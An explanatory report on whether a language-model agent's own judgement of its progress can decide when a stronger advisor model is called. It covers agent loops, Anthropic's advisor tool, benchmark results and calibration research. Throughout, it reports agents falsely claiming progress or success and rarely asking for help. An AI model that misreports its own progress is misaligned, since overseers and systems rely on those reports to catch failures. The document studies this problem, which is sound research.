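# Can a language-model agent's self-assessment of progress be trusted to trigger escalation to a stronger model?

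## How an agent's own report can decide whether a stronger model is called

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works through a task with tools, for example by reading files, running commands or operating a web page, and uses the results to choose its next action. A complex task can take dozens of actions, and the most capable models usually cost the most per action. Many systems therefore give the work to a cheaper model, the executor, and call a stronger model only when needed, either for advice or to take over. This call is known as escalation, and the trigger is the signal and rule that determine when it happens. Often the signal is the executor's self-assessment, its own judgement of whether it is progressing, has finished or will succeed. For instance, Anthropic's advisor tool lets the executor decide when to ask for advice. This kind of trigger is easy to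 build, but an executor that wrongly reports progress won't call the stronger model.

### What ends an agent's run

Developers call the software around the model an agent framework, or harness. It gives the model its tools, runs the loop and applies the stopping rule. Anthropic documents a typical loop for its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents on the Claude models. The framework sends the model the user's request, the list of tools and the conversation so far. The model replies with text, tool requests, or both. The framework runs the requested tools, adds their output to the conversation and calls the model again, until the model replies without a tool request.

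In Anthropic's worked example, a user asks for a fix to some failing login tests. The model runs the tests and gets three failures, reads the two relevant files, edits one, and reruns the tests, which now pass. It then writes that it has fixed the bug and all three tests pass. That message is true, but the loop ended because the model had stopped requesting tools. It would have ended the same way if the model had skipped the second test run and written the same message. Developers can cap the number of turns or the money spent, but without a cap the loop runs until the model finishes on its own.

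GitHub's *The agent loop*, the documentation for the command-line version of its Copilot agent, describes a "purely mechanical" framework in which the model decides when to stop. There are two completion signals. One records that the loop has ended. The other, which appears only if the model issues it, means that "the agent considers the overall task fulfilled". When the agent runs unattended and the loop ends without that declaration, the framework sends the model a message that it has not yet marked the task complete, and the work resumes. The run ends once the model makes the declaration, so the model's claim serves as a control signal. GitHub notes that the loop makes no hidden model calls to check completion.

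An agent's claim that it has completed a task is separate from whether the task is complete. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that ends a conversation by saying it has booked a flight. The outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. Ground truth is a fact like this, which an evaluator can establish without relying on the agent's word. Progress partway through a task needs a finer definition. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated household robots, breaks each task into conditions that the simulator can check. A step counts as progress if a condition becomes true, as no change if every condition stays the same, and as regression if a condition that was true becomes false. If the task is to put a key on a table, picking up the key is progress and dropping it on the way is regression.

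### When the call can come, and on what evidence

A system can call the stronger model before work starts, during it, or after an answer exists. Moslem and Kelleher's (2026) survey, *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, uses "routing" to mean choosing a model from the request alone. In cascading, a small model answers first and a larger one takes over if the answer's estimated quality is too low. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, argues that both leave out the case where a model is partway through its reasoning and already unlikely to succeed. Handing over at that point saves the computation needed to finish an attempt that would probably fail.

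A long agent task offers many points at which a stronger model could be called. *Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) allows a consultation before each new instruction to the executor, when a stall forces a new plan, and just before the result is delivered. A router that acts before any work exists can use the difficulty of the request instead of self-assessment. Deciding whether to call a stronger model during or after the work requires a judgment of how the work is going.

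That judgement comes in three forms, which fail in different ways. The simplest is a stated claim, such as "the tests pass now" or GitHub's declaration of completion. A framework can act directly on this yes-or-no claim.

A stated probability carries more information, in principle. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected such estimates on 100 software-repair tasks. Each estimate came from a second agent, built on the same model as the one that did the work, that could read the code but not run the tests. After seeing the finished patches, GPT-5.2-Codex estimated an average 73% chance of success, while the true rate was 35%. Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77% against a true rate of 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61% against 27%. All three models were poorly calibrated, meaning that their estimated probabilities did not match the observed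 frequencies.

Poor calibration alone could be corrected, for example by halving the estimates of a model that always gives double the true figure. A more serious problem for a trigger is that the models gave nearly the same estimates for successes and failures. GPT-5.2-Codex gave a randomly chosen success a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure 58% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance; the figure was 55% for Claude and 51% for Gemini. Rescaling GPT's estimates afterward reduced its calibration error to about 0.01 but didn't change how they ranked the tasks, and a trigger needs that ranking to select which tasks to escalate. How well estimates made during a run separated successes from failures varied by model and stage. Between the first quarter of a run and its halfway mark, Gemini's figure on the same measure rose from 49% to 64% and Claude's fell from 62% to 52%,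 while GPT's stayed between 51% and 53% throughout. Confidence fell over the course of 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT's, but it fell about as much in runs that later succeeded as in runs that later failed, so a trigger based on falling confidence would have fired on both.

The remaining form uses no report. At each step a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and software can measure how spread out those probabilities are (their entropy) or how far the most likely token is ahead of the second. Because a model can be wrong with very low entropy, Shaikh treats these statistics only as raw evidence and learns from past runs with known results how well they predict eventual success. The method is also hard to use with many commercial services, which return the token probabilities only after the text is complete, or never.

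On some tasks, a system can decide when to escalate without relying on the agent's own report. *Escalate on Failure* (2026) describes a cascade for writing code in which a later stage runs only if an earlier one has failed a test. When no such test exists, the system often has to rely on the agent's own assessment.

The parts of this arrangement come from earlier work on single questions and answers. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had models propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true. Large models were well calibrated when the prompt included worked examples, although models tended to find their own answers more plausible, and a predictor trained to recognise which questions a model could answer lost its calibration on new kinds of task. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *FrugalGPT*, built a cascade that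 called a list of models in turn and stopped at the first answer that a separately trained small model scored above a threshold. It matched the best single model at up to 98% lower cost. Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *AutoMix*, instead had the small model check its own answer against the source text several times, and used the share of "correct" verdicts as its confidence. They expected this signal to be noisy, so they added a router that learned, from as few as 50 examples, how far to trust it. This cut the cost by more than half for comparable performance. In the same month Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, reported that GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 91.5% and then 89.0% over two rounds of reviewing its own answers. When they used the answer key to keep the model from revising correct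 answers, accuracy rose to 97.5%. They attributed the drop to the models' inability to properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct. That result has not held up in its most general form, since Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, found that a range of open models do repair errors planted in their reasoning.

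### Two errors and two ways of counting them

A false-positive progress judgement is a judgement that the work advanced or succeeded when it did not. If escalation depends on the executor reporting trouble, a false positive causes a missed escalation, in which a task that needed the stronger model does not get it. A false negative is a report of no progress when the work did advance. It causes a needless escalation, in which the stronger model is called for a task the executor would have handled alone. Missed escalations are harder to notice than needless ones, because the task looks finished and no extra call appears on the bill.

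In Shaikh's simulation, when 30% of the failing cases produced the signals of a success, the share of cases escalated fell from 47% to 37% and accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The number of failing cases stayed fixed, so the drop in escalation was not due to fewer failures.

Two measures of the error are in use, and they are easy to confuse because both count the same false claims.

- The false-positive rate is, of the cases without real progress or success, the share in which the agent claims it.
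- The false share of claims is, of the claims of progress or success, the share that are false. It equals one minus what statisticians call precision.

Suppose an agent's work is divided into 100 stretches, each ending in a report, and the agent makes no progress in 40 of them.

| | Agent claims progress | Agent claims no progress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real progress | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Real progress | 57 | 3 | 60 |

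The agent claims progress in 36 of the 40 stalled stretches, a false-positive rate of 90%. It claims progress 93 times in all, so 39% of those claims are false. A trigger that calls the stronger model whenever the agent claims no progress would make 7 calls, 4 in stalled stretches and 3 where no help was needed. It would miss the other 36 stalled stretches. A claim of progress also carries almost no information, since it lowers the estimated chance that a stretch is stalled only from 40% to 39%.

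Next give the same kind of agent easier work, so that only 10 stretches in 100 make no progress. It claims progress in 9 of those 10 and in 86 of the other 90. The false share of claims drops to 9 in 95, about 9%, which sounds like a different and far more reliable agent. The false-positive rate is still 90%, and the trigger still misses nine of every ten stalls. The general relation explains why. Let b be the share of stretches without progress, f the false-positive rate and t the share of real progress that the agent claims:

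false share of claims = bf / (bf + (1 − b)t)

If an agent is rarely stuck (b is small), few of its progress reports will be false, even if it reports progress every time it is stuck. An agent whose progress reports are 91% true may therefore never admit to being stuck. The relevant measure for escalation is the false-positive rate f, which is how often the agent reports progress when it is stuck.

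In the example, every stretch without progress needs the stronger model, which is too simple. Sowietzki and colleagues point out that an executor may recover without help, and that advice may be valuable even when the executor appears confident.

A stated probability has a false-positive rate only once someone picks a threshold. Suppose a system escalates whenever the agent's estimate of success is below 0.7. In the data of Kaddour and colleagues, 62% of all estimates on failing tasks were 0.7 or higher, so this trigger would have missed 62% of the failures. The figure was 72% with an ordinary request to review the patch and 45% with an instruction to look for bugs. Kaddour and colleagues did not run such a trigger, so these miss rates are inferences from their counts. They suggest that the false-positive rate depends on the model, the prompt and the threshold, and that changing the prompt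 can change the rate substantially.

### From the error rate to the success of the whole system

How much a given false-positive rate costs depends on how good the two models are. Let w be the share of tasks the executor solves alone. It fails on the remaining 1 − w. Among those failures it claims success in a share f, which leaves a share 1 − f where the trigger fires. If the stronger model rescues a share r of the failures it receives, then

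system success = w + (1 − w)(1 − f)r

If the executor completes 60% of tasks on its own (w = 0.6) and the stronger model fixes half of the failures it receives (r = 0.5), the system succeeds on 80% of tasks when the executor reports every failure (f = 0). When the executor leaves 90% of its failures unreported (f = 0.9), the system succeeds on 62%, so escalation adds 2 percentage points instead of 20. Switching to a stronger model that fixes every failure it receives would raise success only to 64%. Keeping the original stronger model and reducing f to 0.5 would raise it to 70%.

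Shaikh measured w and r in a test on real models. The executor was a small open coding model with 1.5 billion parameters, the stronger model was another with 7 billion, and the tasks were 257 short Python problems with tests. The smaller model solved 62.3% of the problems, and the larger one solved 54 of the 97 that the smaller one failed (55.7%). If failures were detected perfectly, the pair would solve 83.3%. With f = 0.9, the formula gives 64.4%, barely above the smaller model alone.

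The formula assumes that needless calls do no harm, which was nearly true in Shaikh's test. The larger model alone solved 80.9% of the problems, below the pair's 83.3% ceiling, so it failed on about six that the smaller model had solved. Passing it every problem would have lost those six. The formula also leaves out the price of calls, which affects when an agent should hand over. A trigger that always fires has f = 0 and gets a perfect score, even though it means paying for the stronger model on every task.

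A second assumption is that the stronger model is equally likely to fix the failures an executor reports and the ones it misses. Of the 97 failures in Shaikh's test, 43 were on problems that neither model solved. If an executor reports failure mostly on such problems, it calls the stronger model where help is least likely to work, and the system's true success rate is lower than the formula gives. If it falsely claims success mostly on such problems instead, the missed calls matter less than they seem to.

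Finally, the formula assumes one report per task, but an agent in a loop may report many times. If an agent made ten independent reports on a failing task, each with a 0.9 probability of being false, all ten would be false only 35% of the time, so at least one would usually trigger escalation. But the reports are probably not independent, because in the loops that Anthropic and GitHub describe, the model reads the whole conversation before each reply, including its earlier claims of progress.

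## Anthropic's advisor tool, where the working model decides when to ask

Anthropic released the advisor tool on 9 April 2026 for developers who build agents on its Claude models. At launch, the executor, or working model, was Claude Sonnet 4.6 or the smaller, cheaper Haiku 4.5, and the stronger model was Opus 4.6. Anthropic's launch post, *The advisor strategy* (2026), describes an executor that runs the whole task and consults Opus when it meets a decision it can't reasonably solve. Escalation as described there depends on the executor recognising which decisions are beyond its ability. Anthropic's later documentation suggests that much of the benefit comes from calls at predictable points in the work, whether or not the executor has detected a problem.

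### How a consultation works

According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Advisor tool*, the developer adds the advisor to the executor's list of tools, alongside web search or a command line, and names the model that will give the advice. The executor consults the advisor by making an empty tool call. Anthropic's servers then send the advisor the full transcript, including the developer's instructions, the earlier turns, every tool result and whatever the executor has written so far in the current turn. The advisor replies with a plan, a correction or a signal to stop, typically in 400 to 700 tokens. The servers remove the advisor's reasoning and return only the advice, and the executor continues. If the call fails, for example because the advisor is overloaded, the executor gets an error message and continues without advice.

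Since the call is empty, the executor contributes only the timing. An executor that has misunderstood its problem can't mislead the advisor with a badly framed question, and the advisor may spot an error that the executor missed. But the transcript also contains the executor's earlier claims of progress, and the advisor has no tools, so it can't rerun a test or open a file that the executor never opened. When it reviews a finished task, it has only the evidence the executor collected, and the executor has to run any further tests the advisor recommends.

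The tool later came to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The user chooses the advisor model, and Claude decides when to call it. Anthropic's *Escalate hard decisions with the advisor tool* describes the timing as "model-driven rather than rule-based". Users can ask for a consultation in their instructions, but no setting forces or caps the calls. Each call reprocesses the whole transcript at the advisor's rates, so a needless call late in a long task costs more than one near the start. The advisor must rank at least as high as the main model, so Opus can advise Opus. Anthropic suggests that pairing for high-stakes tasks where an independent check matters more than cost.

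### Which calls depend on noticing trouble

According to Anthropic, Claude Code usually asks for advice before it settles on an approach, when it keeps hitting the same error, and before it reports that a task is finished. In its suggested prompt for coding agents, Anthropic also tells the executor to ask when it is considering a change of approach.

| Moment | What prompts the executor to ask | Could a developer fix it in advance? |
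|---|---|---|
| Before committing to an approach | It is about to write, edit or answer | Yes, at the first action that changes a file |
| On a recurring error or a stall | It notices that the work is going badly | Partly, since software can count repeated error messages |
| When considering a change of approach | It doubts its current approach | No |
| Before declaring completion | It believes the task is done | Yes, at the end of every run |

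An executor that wrongly believes it is making progress will miss the calls it should make when stuck or unsure. It will still ask for a completion check if it wrongly believes it has finished, because believing the task is done triggers that call. However, the check adds a call to every successful run, and it never happens if the executor keeps reporting progress but never decides it has finished.

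Even at predictable moments, a prompted call to the advisor depends on the executor following instructions. Anthropic's alternative prompt for Haiku has a "hard rule" that the executor must consult the advisor before its first action that changes a file or the system. The rule, described as "a checkpoint, not a difficulty judgment", applies even to one-line edits. Developers can also force a call on a particular request through the API, but several of the newest executors, including Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, reject forced calls. For those models, Anthropic tells developers to use a written reminder instead.

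Another option is to specify the kinds of decision that need advice. In *Advisor*, a worked example from Anthropic's developer cookbook, Avilla (2026) has a Sonnet 5 agent design the refunds interface of a payments service. The prompt tells it to consult Opus 5 before any decision that would be hard to reverse once other software depends on it, such as how to stop a repeated request from paying a refund twice. In the run shown, the agent consulted Opus 5 once, at a cost of $0.07 out of a total of $0.21. It then wrote that its biggest change was a stronger safeguard against double refunds. That is the agent's own account, and Avilla shows no run without the advisor for comparison. Still, the rule only requires the agent to recognise a type of decision, which it may be able to do even when it misjudges how well the work is going.

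### The launch results

Anthropic's benchmark results are the strongest practical case for letting the working model decide when to ask. Anthropic used 300 software-repair problems in nine programming languages from SWE-bench Multilingual. Sonnet 4.6 with Opus 4.6 as its advisor scored an average of 2.7 percentage points higher than Sonnet alone over five trials, or about eight more problems solved per trial. It also cost 11.9% less per task.

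The gain was much larger for the weaker executor. On BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 hard web-research questions, Haiku 4.5 scored 19.7% alone and 41.2% with the advisor. The pair scored 29% below Sonnet alone, which implies about 58% for Sonnet. The pair cost 85% less per task than Sonnet, but more than Haiku alone. Sonnet also scored higher with the advisor on BrowseComp and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, and cost less per task on both.

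According to the launch post's footnotes, the two Sonnet setups compared on SWE-bench Multilingual differed in thinking setting and prompt as well as in access to the advisor. Sonnet alone used adaptive thinking, a setting in which the model decides how much to reason before it responds. Sonnet with the advisor had thinking turned off and received Anthropic's suggested coding prompt. Customers pay for thinking as output, so some of the 11.9% saving may come from turning it off. Anthropic attributes savings of this kind to good advice reducing the number of tool calls and shortening the conversation, but this comparison can't separate the two effects. The thinking setting probably doesn't explain the higher score, since less reasoning would more likely lower it. The new prompt could account for part of the gain, because it also tells the executor to look around before it starts writing and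 to save its work before the final check.

The Haiku comparison is cleaner because both arms had thinking turned off and Haiku did not get the coding prompt. Haiku had only the tool's built-in description, which encourages a call near the start of a complex task and another when difficulties arise. Each question was attempted only once, but with 1,266 questions, a gain of 21.5 points is far too large to be chance. This shows that a weak executor that decides when to ask can benefit greatly, at least on web research.

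### A newer pairing, and a stronger rival

In July 2026 Anthropic's developer team published results for Sonnet 5 with an advisor from Anthropic's most capable public model class, Fable 5. The test used 482 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software problems. Krohn gives the approximate figures in the podcast transcript *The Open-Weight 2.8-Trillion Parameter Competing at the Frontier*.

| System | Tasks passed | Cost per task |
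|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 alone | 75% | $0.75 |
| Sonnet 5 with a Fable 5 advisor | 84% | $1.40 |
| Fable 5 alone | 92% | over $2 |

The advisor closed about half of the score gap between Sonnet 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic's *Claude models explained* describes this as a score within 10% of Fable 5's at 63% of the price, which is nearly twice the cost of running Sonnet 5 alone. In the launch result, the advisor had raised the score and lowered the cost, but here it raised both.

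*The best Claude model for coding depends on the task*, a vendor's buying guide, reports that Opus 5 alone scored 91.7% on Anthropic's 482-task set at about 60% of Fable 5's cost. If those figures are right, Opus 5 alone scored higher than the pairing and cost slightly less. Anthropic's default advice is to start with the most capable generally available model, because such models often need fewer turns and so cost less per task. Anthropic also warns in the advisor tool's documentation that the benefit shrinks as the executor's ability approaches the advisor's.

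### How often executors fail to ask

None of these results shows how many failing runs never called the advisor. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* reports that Sonnet 5 called Fable 5 roughly once per task. That average could come from one call in every run, or from two calls in half the runs and none in the rest.

Without the missing number, we can't tell whether a better trigger would help. Sonnet 5 alone failed about 25% of the tasks, and the advisor recovered a net 9 percentage points, or 36% of those failures. If Sonnet asked for help in every run that would otherwise have failed, and the advice rescued 36% of them, a better trigger would gain nothing. The score would be the same if Sonnet asked in only 60% of those runs and the advice rescued 60% of the runs where it asked, but then a trigger that caught every failing run could raise the pass rate from 84% to about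 90%. Both scenarios are illustrations based on the published totals, and they assume that advice never spoils a run that would have succeeded.

The benchmarks also don't show whether the executor chose good moments to consult the advisor. Anthropic published no comparison with the same number of advisor calls at other points in the run, so the results show the value of having an advisor available but provide little evidence about timing. The ARIA experiments independently tested rules modelled on these moments, with a separate controller deciding when to consult.

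Anthropic's documentation contains indirect evidence that executors ask too rarely. Anthropic warns that without guidance in the system prompt, executors tend to under-call the advisor in some domains, particularly coding, and recommends a prompt that aims for two or three calls per coding task. It also tested ways to make executors ask more, including a short reminder before the second turn if the executor had not yet consulted the advisor, and a prompt containing the hard rule.

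| Change | Executor or type of work | Approximate effect on score |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Haiku 4.5 | 7 points higher |
| Reminder | Sonnet | No measurable effect |
| Reminder | Opus | Slightly lower |
| Reminder | Work where the first call usually came at turn 7 or later | 3 to 4 points lower |
| Hard-rule prompt | Haiku 4.5, coding | 7.5 points higher |
| Hard-rule prompt | Web research, 1,266 questions | 4 points lower |
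| Hard-rule prompt | Opus, tasks where it had been asking too rarely | 7 to 10 points higher |
| Hard-rule prompt | Opus, mixed work | Roughly no change |

More of Haiku's coding runs succeeded when Anthropic pushed it to call the advisor, which implies that without the push it sometimes needed help but called too late or not at all. This does not prove that Haiku judged those runs to be going well. Anthropic's explanation is that Haiku 4.5 is conservative in applying the default guidance on when to call, and Anthropic published no measurements of Haiku's assessment of its own progress.

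The reminder nominally leaves the decision to the executor, telling it to call the advisor if the task has a non-obvious design decision or a possible failure that it hasn't ruled out. Yet with the reminder, 98% of Haiku attempts and 74% of Sonnet attempts called the advisor immediately. Haiku probably treated the reminder as an unconditional instruction, which would make it a fixed checkpoint in practice. The suggested coding prompt also encourages an early call, because it tells the executor that the advisor adds most of its value on the first call, before the approach has settled. There may be no failure to notice at that stage, so calling the advisor then doesn't require the executor to judge its progress accurately.

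The losses show that adding checkpoints everywhere doesn't reliably improve results. On work where executors normally waited until turn 7 or later, scores were lower with a reminder at turn 2. Anthropic suggests that a call before the executor has gathered context gives the advisor little information and can displace a better-timed call later. The executor's own timing seems to have been better on that work. The hard rule likewise helped Haiku on coding but hurt it on web research, where Anthropic considers Haiku's low default call rate appropriate.

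Anthropic recommends that developers compare the executor alone, the executor with an advisor, and the advisor model alone on their own tasks. Adding a fourth setup that calls the advisor at fixed points would test how well the executor times its calls. The API's usage data records each advisor call separately, so a developer who knows which runs failed can count those in which the executor never called the advisor.

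## When an agent should hand over, and when models do

The advisor tool's benchmark gains don't show whether executors ask at the right moments. Judging that requires a standard for when a call is worth its price, which Shaikh derives in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*. An executor should hand over when its chance of success falls below a certain threshold. A model can estimate its chances well and still use a bad threshold, or the reverse, and models make both mistakes in experiments on when they ask for help.

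### The rule at the last step

Shaikh considers an executor that works through a task in steps and can hand it to a stronger model after any of them. Four quantities matter at the end of the work:

- B is the chance that the executor's finished answer will be correct, given the evidence so far.
- q is the chance that the stronger model will answer correctly.
- γ is the cost of escalating, including computation and delay.
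- L is the cost of a wrong final answer.

At the last step the executor can only submit its answer or hand over. Submitting has an expected cost of (1 − B)L. Handing over costs γ for certain, plus (1 − q)L because the stronger model may fail too. So handing over is cheaper when

γ + (1 − q)L < (1 − B)L

which rearranges to

B < q − γ/L

With q = 0.9, γ = 0.15 and L = 1, the threshold is 0.75. An executor with a 70% chance of being right should hand over, even though it will probably succeed, because the expected loss is 0.30 if it keeps the task and 0.25 if it escalates. At 80%, it should keep the task.

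Only the ratio of γ to L matters, so a developer can use any unit for both. If a handover costs $1 and a wrong answer costs $20 of somebody's time, the executor should hand over whenever its chance of being right is more than 5 percentage points below the stronger model's. If a handover costs as much as a wrong answer, the threshold falls below zero and the executor should never hand over.

### Why the threshold moves during the work

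Before the last step, the cost of the remaining steps favours handing over now. But each step also yields evidence about whether the executor will succeed, which favours waiting because the evidence may change the decision. Waiting is useful even though Shaikh proves that the expected value of the next B equals the current one, just as a share option can be valuable when nobody expects the share price to rise.

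Shaikh's simulation shows how much the value of waiting can matter. The simulated executor solves 60% of tasks and takes up to 40 steps per task, at a cost of 0.002 each. A simple rule compares handing over now with finishing alone. It adds the cost of the remaining steps to the threshold, which raises the threshold to 0.828 at the first step. Since the executor starts with a B of 0.60, this rule handed over 62% of tasks after one step. The best policy, which Shaikh computed by working backwards from the last step, kept the threshold between 0.02 and 0.08 until the end and then raised it to 0.75. It escalated 40% of tasks, compared with 68% for the simple rule, and got 96.0% right instead of 93.4%, at a lower computing cost.

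Under the best policy, the executor waited before handing over because each step cost little. When Shaikh raised the cost per step tenfold, the threshold was close to 1 for the first 20 steps, so the executor should have handed over almost immediately. An agent's steps are tool calls and long replies, which cost far more than single tokens. The price of calling the stronger model can also rise during the work, as it does with Anthropic's advisor, which rereads the whole transcript each time. Shaikh's model holds this price, γ, fixed, so it omits this further reason to ask early.

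### What a wrong belief costs

The rule uses the true chance of success, but a real system has only an estimate. Shaikh calls the resulting extra cost regret: the expected cost of acting on the estimate, minus the expected cost of acting on the true chance. If the threshold is at the point where both options cost the same, then

average regret ≤ L × average gap between the estimated and the true chance

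Suppose an executor at its last step has a 0.3 chance of success but estimates it at 0.9. It keeps the task, with an expected loss of 0.70. Escalating would have meant a loss of 0.25, so the mistake adds 0.45. This is within the bound of 0.60, which is the gap between the estimated and true chances.

The bound holds because a wrong belief causes a loss only when the threshold lies between the belief and the truth. The loss is then L times the distance from the truth to the threshold. That distance, 0.45 here, can't exceed the distance from the truth to the belief. If the same executor had put its chance at 0.7, it would have been off by 0.4 but lost nothing, because it would still have handed over.

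With these numbers, overconfidence can do three times as much damage as underconfidence. An executor loses 0.75 compared with escalating if it keeps a task it would certainly fail, and 0.25 compared with continuing if it hands over a task it would certainly complete.

A badly placed threshold can cause a large loss even when an agent's estimate of its chance of success is nearly perfect. In Shaikh's example, a system escalates when that estimate is below 0.5, but it should escalate below 0.75. An executor that estimates its chance at 0.51 when the true chance is 0.49 keeps the task and loses 0.26, although its estimate is off by only 0.02.

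Shaikh concludes that better calibration matters more than a smarter router. The bound alone doesn't establish that, because it only caps the loss from bad beliefs and doesn't show how large that loss usually is. Estimates must also separate likely successes from likely failures, which calibration alone doesn't guarantee. Shaikh therefore recommends judging estimates by their Brier score, which penalises both poor calibration and poor separation. The score is the average squared difference between the estimate and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure).

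Overconfidence also explains the drop of almost 10 points in accuracy, mentioned earlier, when Shaikh's simulation disguised 30% of the failing tasks as successes. About 40% of the tasks were failures, so this affected about 12 tasks in every 100, and the stronger model would have solved nine in ten of those. The system lost nearly all of those correct answers, and no threshold would have recovered them, because the disguised failures gave the same readings as real successes.

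### A test on real output

Shaikh then tested the approach on the 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder. The evidence came from statistics of the executor's output rather than from asking it about its progress. At each token, Shaikh recorded the entropy of the next-token probabilities, the probability of the chosen token and its lead over the runner-up. A simple statistical model turned the running averages of these numbers into an estimate of B.

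By the end of an answer, the running estimate ranked a random success above a random failure 76% of the time, up from 51% at the start. The rise confirmed one of Shaikh's three preregistered predictions. Entropy at any single moment was less dependable. Between about 25% and 55% of the way through, the gap in entropy between failures and successes collapsed and briefly reversed, because the model looked confident in some wrong answers and hesitant in some correct ones. The running estimate kept the evidence from earlier tokens and stayed steady through this stretch.

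The second confirmed prediction concerned token use. Shaikh compared a system that could stop the executor partway with one that let it finish before deciding whether to escalate. With a threshold of 0.5, the first system escalated 37% of problems, on average 29% of the way through the answer. It solved about 75% of problems, using 30% fewer tokens than the second system needed to reach that level. It also used slightly fewer tokens than the executor alone would have, because stopping failing answers early offset the tokens the stronger model added. However, Shaikh counted tokens from the 7-billion-parameter model and the 1.5-billion-parameter model equally, so the comparison with running the small model alone understates the compute the system used.

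Shaikh's third prediction, that the advantage over simpler methods would shrink as calibration got worse, is the claim most relevant to an overconfident agent. So far only the simulation supports it, because Shaikh didn't test it on real models. The test on real models also used a constant threshold, so it doesn't show whether the more elaborate moving threshold is worth using.

*Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) compared three cascades for grading students' work, each of which passed the small model's low-confidence decisions to a larger model from the same family. The GPT and Claude cascades had no statistically clear loss of quality compared with the large model alone, and the Claude cascade cut costs by 76%. The Gemini cascade did lose quality, which the study attributes to the small Gemini model's poor calibration. This fits Shaikh's prediction, but the three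 families differ in more than calibration.

The same rule can use an agent's own claim of success or failure once someone has measured how often such claims are true. In the earlier example, an agent claimed progress in 93 of 100 stretches of work. If we treat each stretch as a whole task, 57 of the 93 claims of success were true and 3 of the 7 admissions of failure were mistaken. B is therefore 0.61 after a claim of success and 0.43 after an admission of failure. Both are below 0.75, so with Shaikh's costs the system should hand over every task. On the easier work in that example, 86 of 95 claims of success were true and 4 of 5 admissions of failure were mistaken, which makes B 0.91 and 0.80. The system should then never hand over, even when the agent admits failure. In both cases the system should do the same thing whatever the agent answers, so there is no reason to ask for its assessment.

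### When the stronger model would fail too

The rule uses the same q for every task, but a larger model often fails at the tasks a small model fails at. The decision should depend on how far the stronger model's chance of success on the particular task exceeds the executor's. If the executor has a 10% chance and the stronger model 20%, a handover costing 0.15 isn't worth it because it adds only 0.10 to the chance of success, yet the rule with a fixed q of 0.9 would recommend it.

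Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, point out that the small model's uncertainty gives no direct information about the stronger model. Escalation helps most on tasks of medium difficulty, since the small model solves the easy ones and both models fail the hardest. They measured uncertainty by sampling several answers from the small model and checking how much the answers disagreed in meaning. On school mathematics problems, a random wrong answer had a higher uncertainty score than a random correct one 87% of the time. Using the score to decide when to escalate improved accuracy by up to nine percentage points over escalating at random.

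But sampling also costs money. With ten samples per question and 30% of questions escalated, the method saves money only if an answer from the large model costs more than 14 times as much as one from the small model. One of the paper's pairs has models with 1 billion and 12 billion parameters. If cost is proportional to size, the larger one costs only 12 times as much per answer, so calling it every time would be cheaper.

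Moving from single answers to agents is harder still. In *Do I Need the Cloud?*, Younesi (2026) trained a gate to estimate, before each action, whether a small model's proposed tool call would be wrong. The gate used output probabilities, checks on the call's format, agreement between repeated proposals and signs of trouble such as earlier tool errors. Younesi tested it on 100 scripted tasks, averaging about four steps each, that involved calendars, email, files and search. The small model was a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the stronger model was a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion.

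| System | Tasks completed | Actions by the stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 48% | 0% |
| Model chosen once, from the request | 57% | 30% |
| Random escalation | 60% | 30% |
| Escalation by the gate | 69% | 30% |
| Stronger model alone | 82% | 100% |

The gate clearly beat the small model alone, but handing over random steps produced more than half of the same gain. The gate's nine-point lead over random escalation has a 95% interval from slightly below zero to about 19 points. A developer who compared the gate only with the small model would credit its choice of steps with an improvement that came largely from using the stronger model more.

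### Separating belief from threshold

Shaikh chose the threshold and estimated the belief from outside the model. When a model decides for itself whether to ask for help, both are hidden, and we can't infer either from how often it asks. A model that rarely asks may overrate its chances of success, or it may estimate them accurately and proceed anyway. Anthropic found that Haiku 4.5 called its advisor too rarely on coding tasks, and either explanation could account for this.

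DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, designed an experiment to separate the two. Their models escalate to a human rather than a stronger model. In each task, the model makes a yes-or-no prediction about a decision that people really made. The four main tasks are to predict whether a guest will keep a hotel booking, whether a lender will approve a loan, whether readers will label a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer will prefer. In the first turn, the model makes its prediction and gives a one-sentence reason. In the second, it sees that prediction and chooses to act on it or pass the decision to the human.

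The cost rule is a special case of Shaikh's rule in which the human is never wrong (q = 1), because the recorded human choice counts as the correct answer. The model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 1 minus the ratio of the escalation cost to the error cost. If an error costs four times as much as escalating, the threshold is 75%.

To measure the threshold, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told the model how predictable each case was. For a loan, the prompt might add that, according to a decision tree trained on the data, lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. Because the stated accuracy differed between cases, they could plot how often each model escalated at each level. They defined a model's implicit threshold as the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time, so a higher threshold means a more cautious model.

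To measure the model's belief about its accuracy, they removed the hint and recorded how often the model escalated. They then found the stated accuracy that had produced the same escalation rate. If a model escalates 20% of cases without a hint, and also escalates 20% when told its accuracy is 90%, they infer that it behaves as though it were 90% accurate. This inference assumes that the threshold stays the same without the hint, which the experiment can't test.

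The thresholds differed widely, even within model families.

| Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
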